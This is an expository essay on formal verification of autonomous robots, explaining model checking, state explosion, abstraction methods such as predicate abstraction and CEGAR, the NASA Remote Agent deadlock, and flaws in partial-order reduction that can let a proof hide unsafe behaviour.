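# Abstractions that make formal verification of autonomous agents tractable, and the unsafe behaviour they can hide

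## Models, properties and the growth of state spaces

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Its early successes were in computer hardware and communication protocols, and researchers have since applied it to machines that act without a human operator. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed such work on pilotless aircraft, surgical robots, autonomous rovers and a household assistant in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*. They argue that testing and simulation alone give too little evidence to certify such machines. A proof covers every run of a system, including those that nobody tested.

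A proof of safety applies to a mathematical model of what a robot can do. The verifier (a person or a program) can conclude that the robot itself is safe only if the model includes everything the robot can do that bears on the safety requirement. Models that detailed are usually too large to check, so verifiers shrink them by leaving out or merging details. The simplified model is called an abstraction. The details left out may include the behaviour that the engineers wanted to exclude.

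### States, steps and runs

The classical model is a transition system, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write as a tuple (S, A, →, I, AP, L). S is the set of states, I is the set of initial states, and A is a set of actions. The relation → specifies which actions can lead from one state to another. AP is a set of simple true-or-false statements, and L assigns to each state the statements that hold there. A run is a sequence of states that starts in I and follows the transitions in →.

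Consider delivery robots in a warehouse whose floor is a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each robot has a battery with 10 levels. The state of one robot is its cell and battery level, so there are 100 × 10 = 1,000 possible states. At each step the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and at level zero it cannot move. Ten levels are too coarse to determine how much charge a single move uses, so the model allows a move either to leave the level unchanged or to lower it by one. Choices that a model leaves open without assigning them probabilities are called nondeterminism. They represent whatever the modeller does not know or does not want to depend on, such as which robot moves first, and a proof must hold for every possible outcome of these choices. The labels of this model include *collision* (two robots occupy one cell) and *desk₁* (robot 1 is at the delivery desk).

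### Safety and liveness

Verifiers state requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In the linear-time version, LTL, G means "always", F means "now or later", and X means "in the next state". The formula p U q means that p holds until q does, and that q eventually holds. A formula is true of a model if it is true of every run.

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. For the warehouse:

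G ¬collision

In words, no run ever reaches a state in which two robots share a cell. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for instance:

F desk₁

The liveness formula holds if robot 1 eventually reaches the desk in every run. A fleet that never leaves its starting cells satisfies the safety formula but fails the liveness formula, so engineers usually need both.

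*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines the distinction between safety and liveness. It treats a property P as a set of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in P. Avoiding collisions is a safety property because a collision happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. Eventually reaching a desk is a liveness property because a robot that has wandered for a million steps without reaching it may still get there on the next one.

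They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all runs except those in P̄ but outside P. Then L is a liveness property, and the intersection of P̄ and L is P. For example, ¬flat U charger requires that the battery does not run flat before the robot reaches the charger, and that the robot does reach it. The first requirement is a safety property and the second is a liveness property, so a method that can check only safety cannot establish that the robot reaches the charger.

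### Model checking

In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis working separately in France, developed model checking. This method determines whether a temporal-logic formula holds for a finite transition system, using search instead of hand-written proof. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), describes its development.

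To check a safety property, the checker starts from the initial states, follows every possible step, adds each new state to a list and stops when it finds no new ones. If no state on the list carries the label *collision*, the formula holds. If one does, the path leading to it is a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the property. Engineers can replay it step by step to find the cause, and Clarke notes that some people use model checkers for this feature alone.

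A liveness violation is a run that continues forever, or gets stuck, without the required event happening. In a finite model such a run must eventually revisit a state, so the checker looks for a path that ends in a loop. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012) found such counterexamples for a rule meant to keep a robot swarm together. Under the rule, a robot drives forward, turns round when it has too few neighbours in radio range, and turns in a new direction once it regains contact. The property G F conᵢ requires each robot i to be in contact infinitely often. In one model of two robots on a 6 by 6 grid, the checker found a run that settles into a twelve-step loop in which one robot drives west, the other drives south, and they never regain contact.

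### State explosion

LTL model checking takes time proportional to the size of the state graph and exponential in the length of the formula. Formulas are short, so the size of the graph determines what is feasible. If one component has m states, n components running in parallel may have mⁿ, and this exponential growth is called the state explosion problem. Three of the delivery robots have 1,000³ = 10⁹ joint states, and ten have 10³⁰. A finer battery gauge with 100 levels would raise the figure for ten robots to 10⁴⁰.

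Faster hardware makes it practical to list every state for three robots, but not for ten. Wijs and Osama (2024), in *The fast and the capacious*, generated up to 144 million states per second on one graphics processor, compared with 20 million for a rival tool on 32 ordinary processor cores. At 144 million states per second, listing the states of three robots takes about seven seconds, while ten robots would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ years. Using four graphics processors made the tool at most 1.9 times as fast as using one.

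In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could store sets of states as compact logical expressions instead of listing states one at a time. Clarke and colleagues report that by 2009 refinements of this symbolic method had handled systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. A count of 10³⁰ therefore does not by itself rule out checking. But the method depends on the kind of regularities that circuits and protocols tend to have, and for some functions (one output bit of a multiplier is the standard example) the expression grows exponentially. Complexity theory rules out a method that is efficient for every system, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

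The swarm study suggests when this growth becomes a problem in practice. On an n by n grid, with four headings and two modes of motion, r robots have (n × n × 4 × 2)ʳ states. Two robots on a 5 by 5 grid have 40,000 states. Three on an 8 by 8 grid have 2.8 billion, including the extra variables that record whose turn it is to move, and a fourth robot would multiply that count by 512. With all robots moving at once, Dixon and colleagues checked the two-robot cases in under a second each, but three robots on a 6 by 6 grid took more than an hour. Experiments with the same rule typically used swarms of 40 robots.

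### How a model can differ from the system

Whether a verdict on a smaller model also holds for the concrete system depends on which behaviours the simplification added or removed. The concrete system is what the verifier simplifies to make the smaller model, either the actual system or the most detailed model of it.

| Smaller model | The check finds no violation | The check finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
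| Over-approximation: every behaviour of the concrete system, perhaps more | The concrete system is safe | Possibly a false alarm |
| Under-approximation: some behaviours of the concrete system and no others | Nothing follows about the rest | The fault is real |
| Exact reduction: fewer states, same answer to the question asked | The concrete system is safe | The fault is real |
| Model that adds some behaviours and drops others | Nothing follows | Possibly a false alarm |
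| Random sample of the concrete system's runs | An estimate of the probability of failure | The fault is real |

Merging states normally gives an over-approximation. Partial-order reduction and symmetry reduction are exact for suitable properties, bounded model checking under-approximates, and statistical model checking works from samples. A method is sound if its verdict "safe" is always true of the system it is meant to cover. Over-approximations and exact reductions are sound. Bounded and statistical model checking cannot support an unqualified "safe", but they can still be very good at finding faults.

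The warehouse example shows how easily a model can move from one row to another. Suppose three robots follow each other along one-way aisles, and a modeller who wants to prove G ¬collision leaves out the battery. Each robot now has 100 states, and the three together have a million instead of a billion. If the modeller allows every robot to move or stand still at any time, the small model contains every run of the large one, plus some in which a robot drives on with an empty battery. The small model is then an over-approximation, so a proof of G ¬collision also holds for the large model. A counterexample needs checking, because it may be spurious, meaning that the concrete system cannot perform that run. Now suppose the modeller decides that a robot without a battery has no reason to stop, and makes every robot move at every step. The model still contains the impossible runs, but it no longer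 contains those in which a robot's battery runs out in the aisle and the next robot hits it. The check may well find no collision, but that would not prove that the real fleet avoids them.

Timing can have the same effect. Dixon and colleagues modelled the same swarm rule in four ways: all robots moving at once, strict turns, turns in varying order, and a free-running version in which one robot may take many steps before another takes any. For two robots, the property held on every grid they tried when both moved at once, and failed on every grid under the other three. The turn-taking models leave out simultaneous moves and the simultaneous model leaves out waiting for a turn, so a result for one does not carry over to the other. The team had expected the free-running model to be the most realistic, since real robots share no clock. They chose simultaneous movement because their robots check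 for radio contact several times per movement step and so react to a loss of contact at nearly the same moment. That choice is sensible, and the resulting runs resembled those of the real robots, but the proof for two robots depends on it.

### Three ways a correct proof can mislead

A correct proof can still give a false picture of the system. The reduction may remove behaviour that was in the detailed model, the detailed model may have omitted that behaviour from the start, or the model may include it but the property may not cover it. The swarm study contains and discusses an example of each.

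The model keeps the number of states finite by letting the grid wrap round, so a robot that leaves at the northern edge reappears at the southern one. Two robots driving apart in neighbouring columns can then meet again on the far side and count as reconnected, whereas on an open floor they would separate for good. The reduced model therefore omits a failure, the permanent separation of the two robots. A proof shows that, when robots move simultaneously, a failing run that does not depend on the wrap-around can be extended to every larger grid. The proof does not extend the favourable results for two robots, which cover only the grid sizes checked. In principle, though, losses of this kind can be studied mathematically, because the detailed and reduced models are both mathematical objects and one can prove how they relate.

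No such proof is available where the detailed model omits something physical. In the swarm models, radio contact is perfect up to a fixed number of squares and absent beyond it, whereas real sensors become unreliable near the limit of their range. Sifakis, in his part of the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, asks for a checkable relation between system and model that ensures whatever is true of the model is true of the system. Engineers can generate exact models of digital circuits from the design files, but he wrote in 2009 that nobody knew how to build equally faithful models of hardware and software together. The position is little better for robots with learned controllers. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can faithfully represent the environment, and add that such models themselves explode in size.

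The property being verified can also be too weak. The formula G F conᵢ requires each robot to keep regaining contact with at least one other. A swarm of four satisfies it even if the swarm splits into two pairs that drive off in different directions and never meet again. Dixon and colleagues point this out and note that it cannot happen with their two or three robots, but for a larger swarm, a correct proof of the same formula would not show that the swarm stays together. A program can test whether a set of requirements is consistent, but, as Sifakis observes, there is no agreement even on what it would mean for the set to be complete.

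## Merging states into a smaller model (the 1990s)

Leaving the battery out of the warehouse model was safe only when the robots could still stand idle. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, gave a rule that settles such cases mechanically. Once the verifier chooses which states to merge, the rule determines which steps the smaller model must have. The basic idea is to run an ordinary model checker on a small finite substitute for a huge or infinite system, and Cousot and Cousot (1999) trace it to a 1992 paper by Clarke and others. The Cousots had introduced a related theory, abstract interpretation, in 1977, and it served mainly to help compilers analyse programs.

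### Existential abstraction

Let M be the concrete system, with states S, initial states I and steps →. The verifier chooses a function h from S onto a smaller set Ŝ, and h merges two states if it gives them the same value. The smaller model M̂ then follows from three conditions:

- ŝ is an initial state of M̂ if some s in I has h(s) = ŝ.
- M̂ has a step ŝ → t̂ if M has a step s → t with h(s) = ŝ and h(t) = t̂.
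- h may merge two states only if they agree on every simple statement that appears in the property, and the merged state takes the labels they share.

The method is called existential abstraction because a group of merged states can take a step if at least one state in it can.

The map h(cell, level) = cell drops the battery level. A robot with a flat battery can only stand still, so the rule requires the merged state to allow standing still as well as moving. The model with forced moves allowed only moving.

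A finer map keeps a little information about the battery by sending level 0 to *flat* and levels 1 to 9 to *charged*. Each robot then has 200 states, and three robots have 8 million instead of a billion. Since a move from level 1 can empty the battery, any charged robot in M̂ can go flat after one move. A real robot that has just left the charger cannot, so the smaller model includes some impossible runs.

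Building M̂ directly from the definition can require building M first, and M is too large to build. Clarke, Grumberg and Long avoid this by working from the program text. Their compiler replaces each basic operation, such as addition or comparison, with a version that works on merged values. The resulting model may have more steps than the definition requires, but never fewer. They used this method to verify a circuit design with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

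### Why a proof carries over

Suppose a linear-time formula φ is true of M̂. To show that it is true of M, take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of M and apply h to each state. The state h(s₀) is initial in M̂ because s₀ is initial in M. For every i, M̂ has a step from h(sᵢ) to h(sᵢ₊₁) because M has one from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. The sequence h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is therefore a run of M̂, so φ is true of it. The two runs have the same labels at every position, and whether φ holds depends only on those labels, so φ is true of the original run too. Since that run was arbitrary, φ is true of M.

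The argument works for any property that every run must satisfy, but it fails for properties about what is possible. One such property is that a robot can always still reach a charger. This holds from every cell in the model without batteries, because every robot there can always drive, but in the concrete system a robot with a flat battery cannot move.

Absence of deadlock does not carry over, for a similar reason. A deadlock is a state from which the system cannot continue, and merging can put such a state in a group with others that can. The group as a whole can then continue, so the deadlock disappears from the model. The theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns infinite runs and a stuck run is finite. Verifiers can let a stuck state repeat forever, which makes the run infinite, and then prove that useful events keep happening. According to a footnote, one of the three authors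 thought this was the better thing to prove, preferring "systems that will do something useful to those that might".

A counterexample in M̂ may still be spurious. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues illustrate this in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If h merges green and yellow into a single state *go*, the step from green to yellow becomes a step from *go* to itself. The light in the smaller model can then stay on *go* forever, which violates the requirement that it keeps returning to red. Merging often creates such loops, so liveness properties are especially prone to false alarms.

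A merge can also be exact, so that every formula has the same answer in both models. This happens if merged values give the same result in every basic operation of the program. In the experience of Clarke, Grumberg and Long, this requirement generally allows very little simplification. Most verifiers accept false alarms to get a model small enough to check.

### Two robots that swap places

The theorem requires both the labels and the steps to be right, and a grid model of moving robots can get both wrong. Suppose the warehouse cells are one metre wide and each robot is a disc 60 centimetres across. A central planner moves all the robots at once, by at most one cell per clock tick, and never sends two robots to the same cell. Robot 1 stands at the centre of cell c and robot 2 at the centre of the neighbouring cell d. The planner tells them to swap cells.

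The state is (c, d) before the tick and (d, c) after it. No two robots share a cell in either state, so a model checker correctly reports that G ¬collision holds. But on the warehouse floor, the robots drive straight at each other. Their centres start a metre apart and approach at two metres per tick, so the robots collide a fifth of the way through the step.

The grid removed each robot's position within its cell. The state (c, d) therefore covers both robots a safe distance apart at the centres of c and d and robots touching across the shared border. The condition on labels forbids merging states in which the robots touch with states in which they don't. The clock removed everything that happens between ticks, including the moment of impact. That moment has no counterpart in the model's run, so the proof above, which needs a counterpart for every state, does not apply.

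Making only the cells or only the clock finer does not help. With smaller cells and the same clock, the robots still jump past each other between ticks. With the same cells and a clock three times as fast, the model passes through (c, d), (c, d), (d, c) and (d, c), and the robots still never share a cell. A detailed model would need both smaller cells and a faster clock, which would make its state space far larger.

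A cheaper remedy is to strengthen the property. The model does contain the swap as a step, so a formula can exclude it. For every ordered pair of neighbouring cells c and d, the verifier adds:

G ¬(robot 1 in c ∧ robot 2 in d ∧ X(robot 1 in d ∧ robot 2 in c))

This catches every head-on swap and adds no states, but it misses some other collisions. If four robots on a two-by-two block of cells each move one cell clockwise, no two swap places or share a cell. But as one robot drives towards a corner, the next drives away from it at a right angle, and their centres come within 71 centimetres of each other, so robots 80 centimetres across would collide.

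A safer model has a moving robot occupy both the cell it is leaving and the cell it is entering until the step is over. A robot that fits inside one cell always lies within those two, so two robots that collide must share a cell. The original property then fails for the swap and for the rotation. It also fails for a convoy in which each robot enters the cell that the robot ahead is vacating, although those robots stay a metre apart. The simpler description causes this false alarm, which engineers can avoid by leaving an empty cell between robots or adding detail to the model.

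### Predicate abstraction

So far h has simplified each variable separately, but safety often depends on how variables relate. Whether a robot can get back to its charger depends on how its battery level compares with its distance from the charger. In *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997), Graf and Saidi merged states according to such relations and used the theorem prover PVS to work out the steps between the merged states.

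The verifier supplies predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the program's variables. An abstract state records which of them are true. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, even if the variables have infinitely many possible values. The tool then builds the model as follows:

1. It starts from the truth values that hold initially.
2. For each action possible in the current abstract state, it takes the predicates one by one and asks the prover whether the predicate must be true afterwards, and whether it must be false.
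3. If the prover establishes one of these, the tool records it. If the prover establishes neither, the tool allows both values.
4. It repeats this for every new abstract state until no more appear.

An example is the predicate p, "the battery level is at least the number of moves to the charger". If p is true and the robot moves one cell closer, the distance falls by one and the battery level by at most one, so the prover can show that p remains true. If the robot moves one cell away, p may become false or stay true, depending on how much spare charge the robot had, so the small model allows both outcomes. With p alone, a verifier can prove that a robot which heads straight for the charger while p is true will not run out of charge on the way, without listing any combination of cell and battery level.

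Provers sometimes fail to find a proof that exists. When this happens, the tool allows both values of a predicate where only one is possible, which adds behaviour but removes none, so the method remains sound. The method can require many proofs, up to two per abstract state for each combination of a predicate and an action, and Graf and Saidi considered a few thousand successor computations the practical limit. For the alternating-bit protocol, a standard method of sending messages over an unreliable line, their tool submitted 34 statements to the prover and built a model of five abstract states in 68 seconds.

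How well the method works depends on the choice of predicates. Graf and Saidi recommend using the program's own conditions for taking an action, and adding more predicates if the property cannot be proved. They shared the 2022 Computer Aided Verification conference award for this work, and Graf considers predicate abstraction as relevant now as it was in the 1990s. Researchers have since used it to verify neural policies.

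### Refining the model after a false alarm

When a check of M̂ fails, someone has to find out whether the counterexample is real and, if it isn't, which detail to restore. Robert Kurshan had already used false counterexamples to decide which omitted variables to restore. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues published a method that works automatically and can restore part of a variable. It is usually called CEGAR, after the title of their paper, "Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement".

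For example, a robot enters a one-way aisle three cells long with a full battery (level 9). The property to verify is that the battery never runs flat in the aisle. The first model distinguishes only *flat* (level 0) from *charged* (levels 1 to 9).

1. The checker finds a counterexample in which the robot is charged in the first cell and flat in the second.
2. The program replays this path in the concrete system, keeping track of all the states that fit. In the first cell only level 9 fits. One move from there leads to level 9 or 8, never to 0, so no concrete state fits the second step and the counterexample is spurious.
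3. The program looks at the last group that it could still reach, *charged* in the first cell. The state it actually reached has level 9. The state responsible for the false step has level 1. The abstraction had merged them, so the program separates them and puts the remaining levels with level 1. The groups are now {9}, {1–8} and {0}.
4. The checker runs again and finds a longer path, with level 9 in the first cell, a level between 1 and 8 in the second, and level 0 in the third. A replay reaches only level 8 in the second cell, and from there a move cannot empty the battery. The program splits off level 8, which gives {9}, {8}, {1–7} and {0}.
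5. In the third model the robot cannot go flat before its third move, which takes it out of the aisle. The property holds, and by the theorem it holds of the concrete robot.

Four groups were enough to replace the full model's ten levels. In an aisle ten cells long, the robot makes nine moves to reach the last cell, and each move may use a level. For that aisle, the loop would end with a counterexample that the concrete system can perform, and the program would report it as a real fault.

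For a finite system the loop must end, because each round splits a group and a group with a single state cannot be split. The guarantee covers properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops. The final model may not be small, and in the worst case it could be the full concrete system. Finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected, so the program uses a quick rule such as the one in step 3.

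Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues tried CEGAR on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. The version they used had about 500 storage elements, and two leading model checkers had failed to verify it. Their program simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unknown bug. But Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design by hand, cutting it from about 61,500 lines to 10,600. CEGAR only guarantees agreement with the model it starts from, so it could not reveal a fault that the engineers' cuts had removed.

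### Remote Agent before its flight

NASA did the simplifying by hand when it first applied model checking to the Remote Agent, a program that controlled a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. The program flew on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. One part made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked parts of the Executive in 1997 and again in 1999.

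Tasks in the Executive depend on conditions aboard the spacecraft, such as a camera being on. A task locks a condition in a table so that no other task can work against it. If a locked condition unexpectedly stops holding, a monitoring process called the daemon must detect this and interrupt the tasks that rely on the condition. The daemon sleeps until something changes in the lock table or in the database of current conditions.

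In April and May 1997 the group turned about 3,000 lines of LISP code into a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN. The model kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details and included only a few tasks and conditions. Building it took about twelve person-weeks, and checking it took about one week. SPIN searched each version of the model exhaustively, using partial-order reduction, which skips redundant orderings of steps. The versions had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and each run took at most 20 seconds.

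The group checked two properties. The first was that every task releases its locks before it ends. The second was that whenever a locked condition breaks, all tasks relying on it eventually stop. The group found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The developers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

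One of the five lay in how the daemon goes to sleep. Each kind of event has a counter that goes up whenever the event occurs. After checking the table, the daemon compares the counters with the values it last saw. If they have not changed, it calls a function that puts it to sleep until the next event. SPIN found a run in which an event occurs after the comparison but before the daemon is asleep. The comparison misses the event, and the wake-up signal arrives while the daemon is still awake, so the daemon goes to sleep without handling the problem. The group proposed making the comparison and the call to sleep a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

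A slightly coarser model would have hidden this error. If the modellers had treated "compare, then sleep" as one indivisible step, they would have modelled the corrected program instead of the real one, and SPIN would have found nothing wrong there. They kept the two steps separate, though no theorem required this. Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that their simplifications preserved errors, and that the model may have left some out. All the errors it revealed were also in the LISP code, so the 1997 check was good evidence that the Executive contained faults, but not that those were the only ones.

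### The deadlock in space

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, gives the flight team's account. At about seven the next morning, Pacific time, the controllers noticed that the Remote Agent had failed to order the ion engine to stop thrusting. The Executive had stopped carrying out its plan, although the spacecraft was healthy. The team collected data and ended the experiment. By then, the program had met about 70% of its objectives.

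By late afternoon the team had found the cause, a missing critical section in the code that runs plans. One task compared an event counter with its own copy, found no change and prepared to sleep until the next event. That event occurred before the task began waiting, so the task missed it. The other task would produce another such event only after a signal from the first, so the two deadlocked. The daemon had contained the same error pattern two years earlier.

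Testing had not revealed the fault. Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level tests on the flight test bed, and Nayak and colleagues count thousands of times on the ground when the race between the two tasks resolved correctly. Testers do not control the order in which tasks run, which varies with whatever else the computer is doing. More tests of the same kind might still have missed the fault, whereas a model checker tries every order its model allows.

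The flight team wrote a correction, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because they thought that it had not been tested enough and that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run. That Friday, the uncorrected program ran a new six-hour scenario and met its remaining objectives.

The 1997 check missed the deadlock because of its scope, not because its model had merged away the fault. Programmers wrote the faulty code after that check had ended, in a subsystem it had not covered, so even a perfectly sound abstraction of the 1997 code would have missed the deadlock. Havelund and colleagues add that the group's task had been to evaluate the technology, and that the group had neither the mission nor the resources to verify the whole Executive. Still, the same mistake entered the program again after the group had identified the pattern and proposed a remedy.

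### A counter that ran modulo three

After the failure, the flight team challenged the Ames group to find the error with formal methods, without telling them where it was. The group knew only that it involved communication between a planning process and an Executive process. The subsystem had about 10,000 lines of LISP, according to Lowry's later review of NASA's work, *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*. Some members began reading the code on a Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others modelled these lines in Java without being told what looked wrong. By Sunday morning they had a model, and a tool called Java PathFinder translated it for SPIN, which reported the deadlock.

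The test was not fully blind, because members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. People narrowed 10,000 lines to a small fragment by reading them, and the checker then confirmed that the suspected fault could occur. The fragment was small enough to simplify in about two hours.

The event counter in the real program can grow without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states. The modellers therefore made it count modulo 3 (0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, ...). Havelund and colleagues note that they had not proved that errors in the original program would still appear in the model after this change.

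Suppose the counter is at 0 when the task copies it, and exactly three events occur before the task compares the counter with the copy. In the real program the counter is now 3 and the copy is 0, so the task stays awake and handles the events. In the model the counter has gone through 1 and 2 and back to 0. It matches the copy, so the task goes to sleep with three events unhandled. The same mismatch between model and program occurs after any larger multiple of three events. The model has gained a run that the program cannot perform and lost the run in which the task carries on. A check of the model will miss any fault that arises only on the lost run.

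Counting modulo 3 can be sound. Clarke, Grumberg and Long used remainders to verify a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, checking the results modulo 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. Remainders work well there because the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. Equality of two counters depends on more than their remainders, since 0 and 3 have the same remainder modulo 3. Under existential abstraction, a comparison of counters with equal remainders must therefore allow both "equal" and "not equal". The Java model allowed only "equal", so it was not an over-approximation.

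The deadlock it revealed was still real, because one event at the wrong moment is enough to cause it. The lost run probably did no harm in this fragment either. If the second task is the only source of these events, and sends each new one only after a fresh signal from the first, three cannot accumulate before the comparison. But this argument depends on how the two tasks behave, so somebody would have to make it again after every change to the program. It would fail for the 1997 daemon, because any change in the lock table or the database raises a counter, and several changes could occur during one check.

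The group later removed the need for such arguments with a tool that performs predicate abstraction on Java programs. The tool replaced the counters with true-or-false variables. One recorded whether the task's copy equals the event counter, and another whether the copy is at least as large. An automatic prover computed how each action changes these variables.

When an event occurs, the counter goes up by one. If it was equal to the copy before, it no longer is. If the two already differed, the equality variable alone does not determine whether they now match, because a copy that was exactly one ahead would. The abstract program must then allow both answers. The variable that records their order can rule out a match when the copy is behind, because the counter only moves further ahead. The table shows what the task does in each version when it compares the two.

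| Events since the task copied the counter | Real program | Counter modulo 3 | Equality variable only | Equality and order variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sleeps | Sleeps | Sleeps | Sleeps |
| 1 | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |
| 2 | Carries on | Carries on | Either | Carries on |
| 3 | Carries on | Sleeps | Either | Carries on |

With the equality variable alone, the model may produce a false alarm after two or more events, but it always includes the real behaviour. Adding the order variable removes the false alarm. The modulo-3 counter includes the real behaviour for up to two events but omits it at three.

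Deadlocks need separate attention because merging states can hide them. The merge is harmless here because the new variables replace only the counters. The model still records which tasks are asleep, and every concrete state in which both tasks sleep, each waiting for the other, is a deadlock. If the merge had also combined states where a task is asleep with states where it is awake, the model could have contained a transition out of the deadlock that the real program lacks.

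The tool still relied on people to choose the predicates, and a poor choice could leave a model too coarse to prove anything. Lowry reports that by 2002 the Ames tools could build both over-approximations and under-approximations, but that the group mostly used over-approximations, accepting spurious errors to avoid missing real ones. By his figures, one person could analyse 30 lines of code a day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002.

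## Ignoring the order of steps and the identity of agents (from the 1990s)

Predicate abstraction depends on people choosing good predicates, but a model of several robots also contains repetition that a program can remove without such choices. Partial-order reduction skips redundant orderings of the same moves, and symmetry reduction skips situations that differ from one already covered only in which robot is which. Both reductions give the same result as checking the full model, but only if the system and the property meet certain conditions. If a condition fails, the reduced model can omit unsafe runs, and the checker may then report a dangerous system as safe.

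### Steps that commute

*Partial-Order Reduction Is Hard*, by Herbreteau, Larroze-Jardiné and Walukiewicz, gives a minimal example in which one process sets x to 2 and another sets y to 3. The outcome is the same whichever goes first, so a checker usually needs to explore only one order. The savings grow quickly with the number of processes. If ten robots in ten separate aisles each make one move, the moves can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A single order passes through only 11 of those states.

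Two steps are independent if neither prevents the other and both orders lead to the same state. Suppose robot A is in its parking bay and robot B is out on the floor. Step a moves A out of its bay, and step b moves B into a different bay.

```
               A in, B out
            a ↙           ↘ b
    A out, B out         A in, B in
            b ↘           ↙ a
               A out, B in
```

The steps are independent, but whether the checker may skip a path depends on the property. If the property concerns only a third robot elsewhere in the warehouse, the checker needs to explore only one of the two paths. If the property is that at least one of A and B is always parked, only the left-hand path violates it, so a checker that explored only the right-hand path would miss the violation.

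One of the oldest forms of partial-order reduction selects in each state a set of steps to explore, called the ample set, and postpones the rest. Four conditions are meant to ensure that this loses nothing that matters:

1. If the system can take any step, the ample set contains at least one possible step. Otherwise the search would stop where the system can continue.
2. In every run from the current state, some step in the ample set happens before any outside step that depends on the set. Suppose a robot C is two moves from A's exit and its second move would block A. That move could come before a, so the checker may not explore a alone.
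3. If the checker postpones any step, the steps it explores must not change the truth of any statement in the property. Steps a and b both change which robots are parked, so for the parking property the checker must explore both.
4. Every loop in the reduced graph contains a state in which the checker explores all possible steps. Without this condition, the checker could follow a robot round an empty aisle, arrive back where it started, and never explore the move with which another robot causes a collision.

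The property also must not depend on how many steps pass without a relevant change. "A parks before B does" is suitable, but "A parks within two steps" is not, because the reduction changes the number of steps between relevant events.

There are usually many ways to choose the sets, and some shrink the model far more than others. Herbreteau and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get close to the smallest reduced model, even for programs without loops that only write variables and wait for values. Tools therefore rely on rules of thumb, which affect how much the model shrinks. The answer stays correct as long as the chosen sets meet the conditions.

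### Errors in the reduction algorithms

The algorithms that enforce these conditions are intricate, and so are their correctness proofs. Neele, Valmari and Willemse (2021) found an error in a theorem from 1992, which they describe in *A Detailed Account of the Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction*. They also describe an earlier discovery by the computer scientist Stephen Siegel, who showed in 2019 that a standard algorithm combining ample sets with on-the-fly checking is incorrect. The algorithm had been in print for more than twenty years, and popular tools use it. It is the basis for the reduction in SPIN, the model checker that NASA used on the Remote Agent.

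In on-the-fly checking, the checker turns the negation of the property into a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. It then explores pairs of a system state and an automaton state without first building the system's whole graph, so it can stop as soon as it finds a violation.

Siegel's counterexample is tiny. A flag starts off, one step turns it on permanently, and another step changes nothing and can repeat forever. The property forbids runs in which the flag is off for a while and then on forever, so turning the flag on violates it. The automaton has two states. In *before*, the flag must be off, and in *after*, it must be on. While the flag is off, the automaton may stay in *before* or move to *after*, and the checker must try both:

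- If the automaton moves to *after*, the algorithm explores only the step that changes nothing. The flag is still off, *after* requires it to be on, and the branch ends.
- If the automaton stays in *before*, the algorithm explores both steps. When the flag comes on, *before* requires it to be off, and that branch ends too.

In the violating run, the automaton moves to *after* at the same moment as the flag comes on, and the algorithm never tries this combination. The four conditions still hold as the algorithm applies them. The only loop the reduced search finds before the violation is the one where nothing changes and the automaton stays in *before*, and there the algorithm explores every step. The mistake is selecting steps according to the automaton's next state, which allows the algorithm to use a full set for one automaton move and a reduced set for another from the same starting pair.

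SPIN found the violation without partial-order reduction but reported no errors with it. Since the reduction only omits steps, this flaw cannot cause false alarms, and the errors that NASA's group found with SPIN were real. Selecting steps by the automaton's current state fixes this example but fails for a slightly larger automaton. Siegel proved that this fix is correct for automata in a special normal form, and any suitable automaton can be converted to that form.

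The error that Neele and colleagues found is in the theory of stubborn sets, a close relative of ample sets. The theory treats a step as invisible if taking it never changes the truth of a statement in the property. But moving such a step earlier can change whether the property holds. Suppose a robot has an alarm that someone can mute only while it is silent. Muting is invisible, because the alarm is silent before and after. In one order, a fault sets off the alarm, a repair silences it, and then someone mutes it. If the muting comes first, the alarm never sounds, although the final state is the same. The faulty theorem allowed a checker to replace one order with the other.

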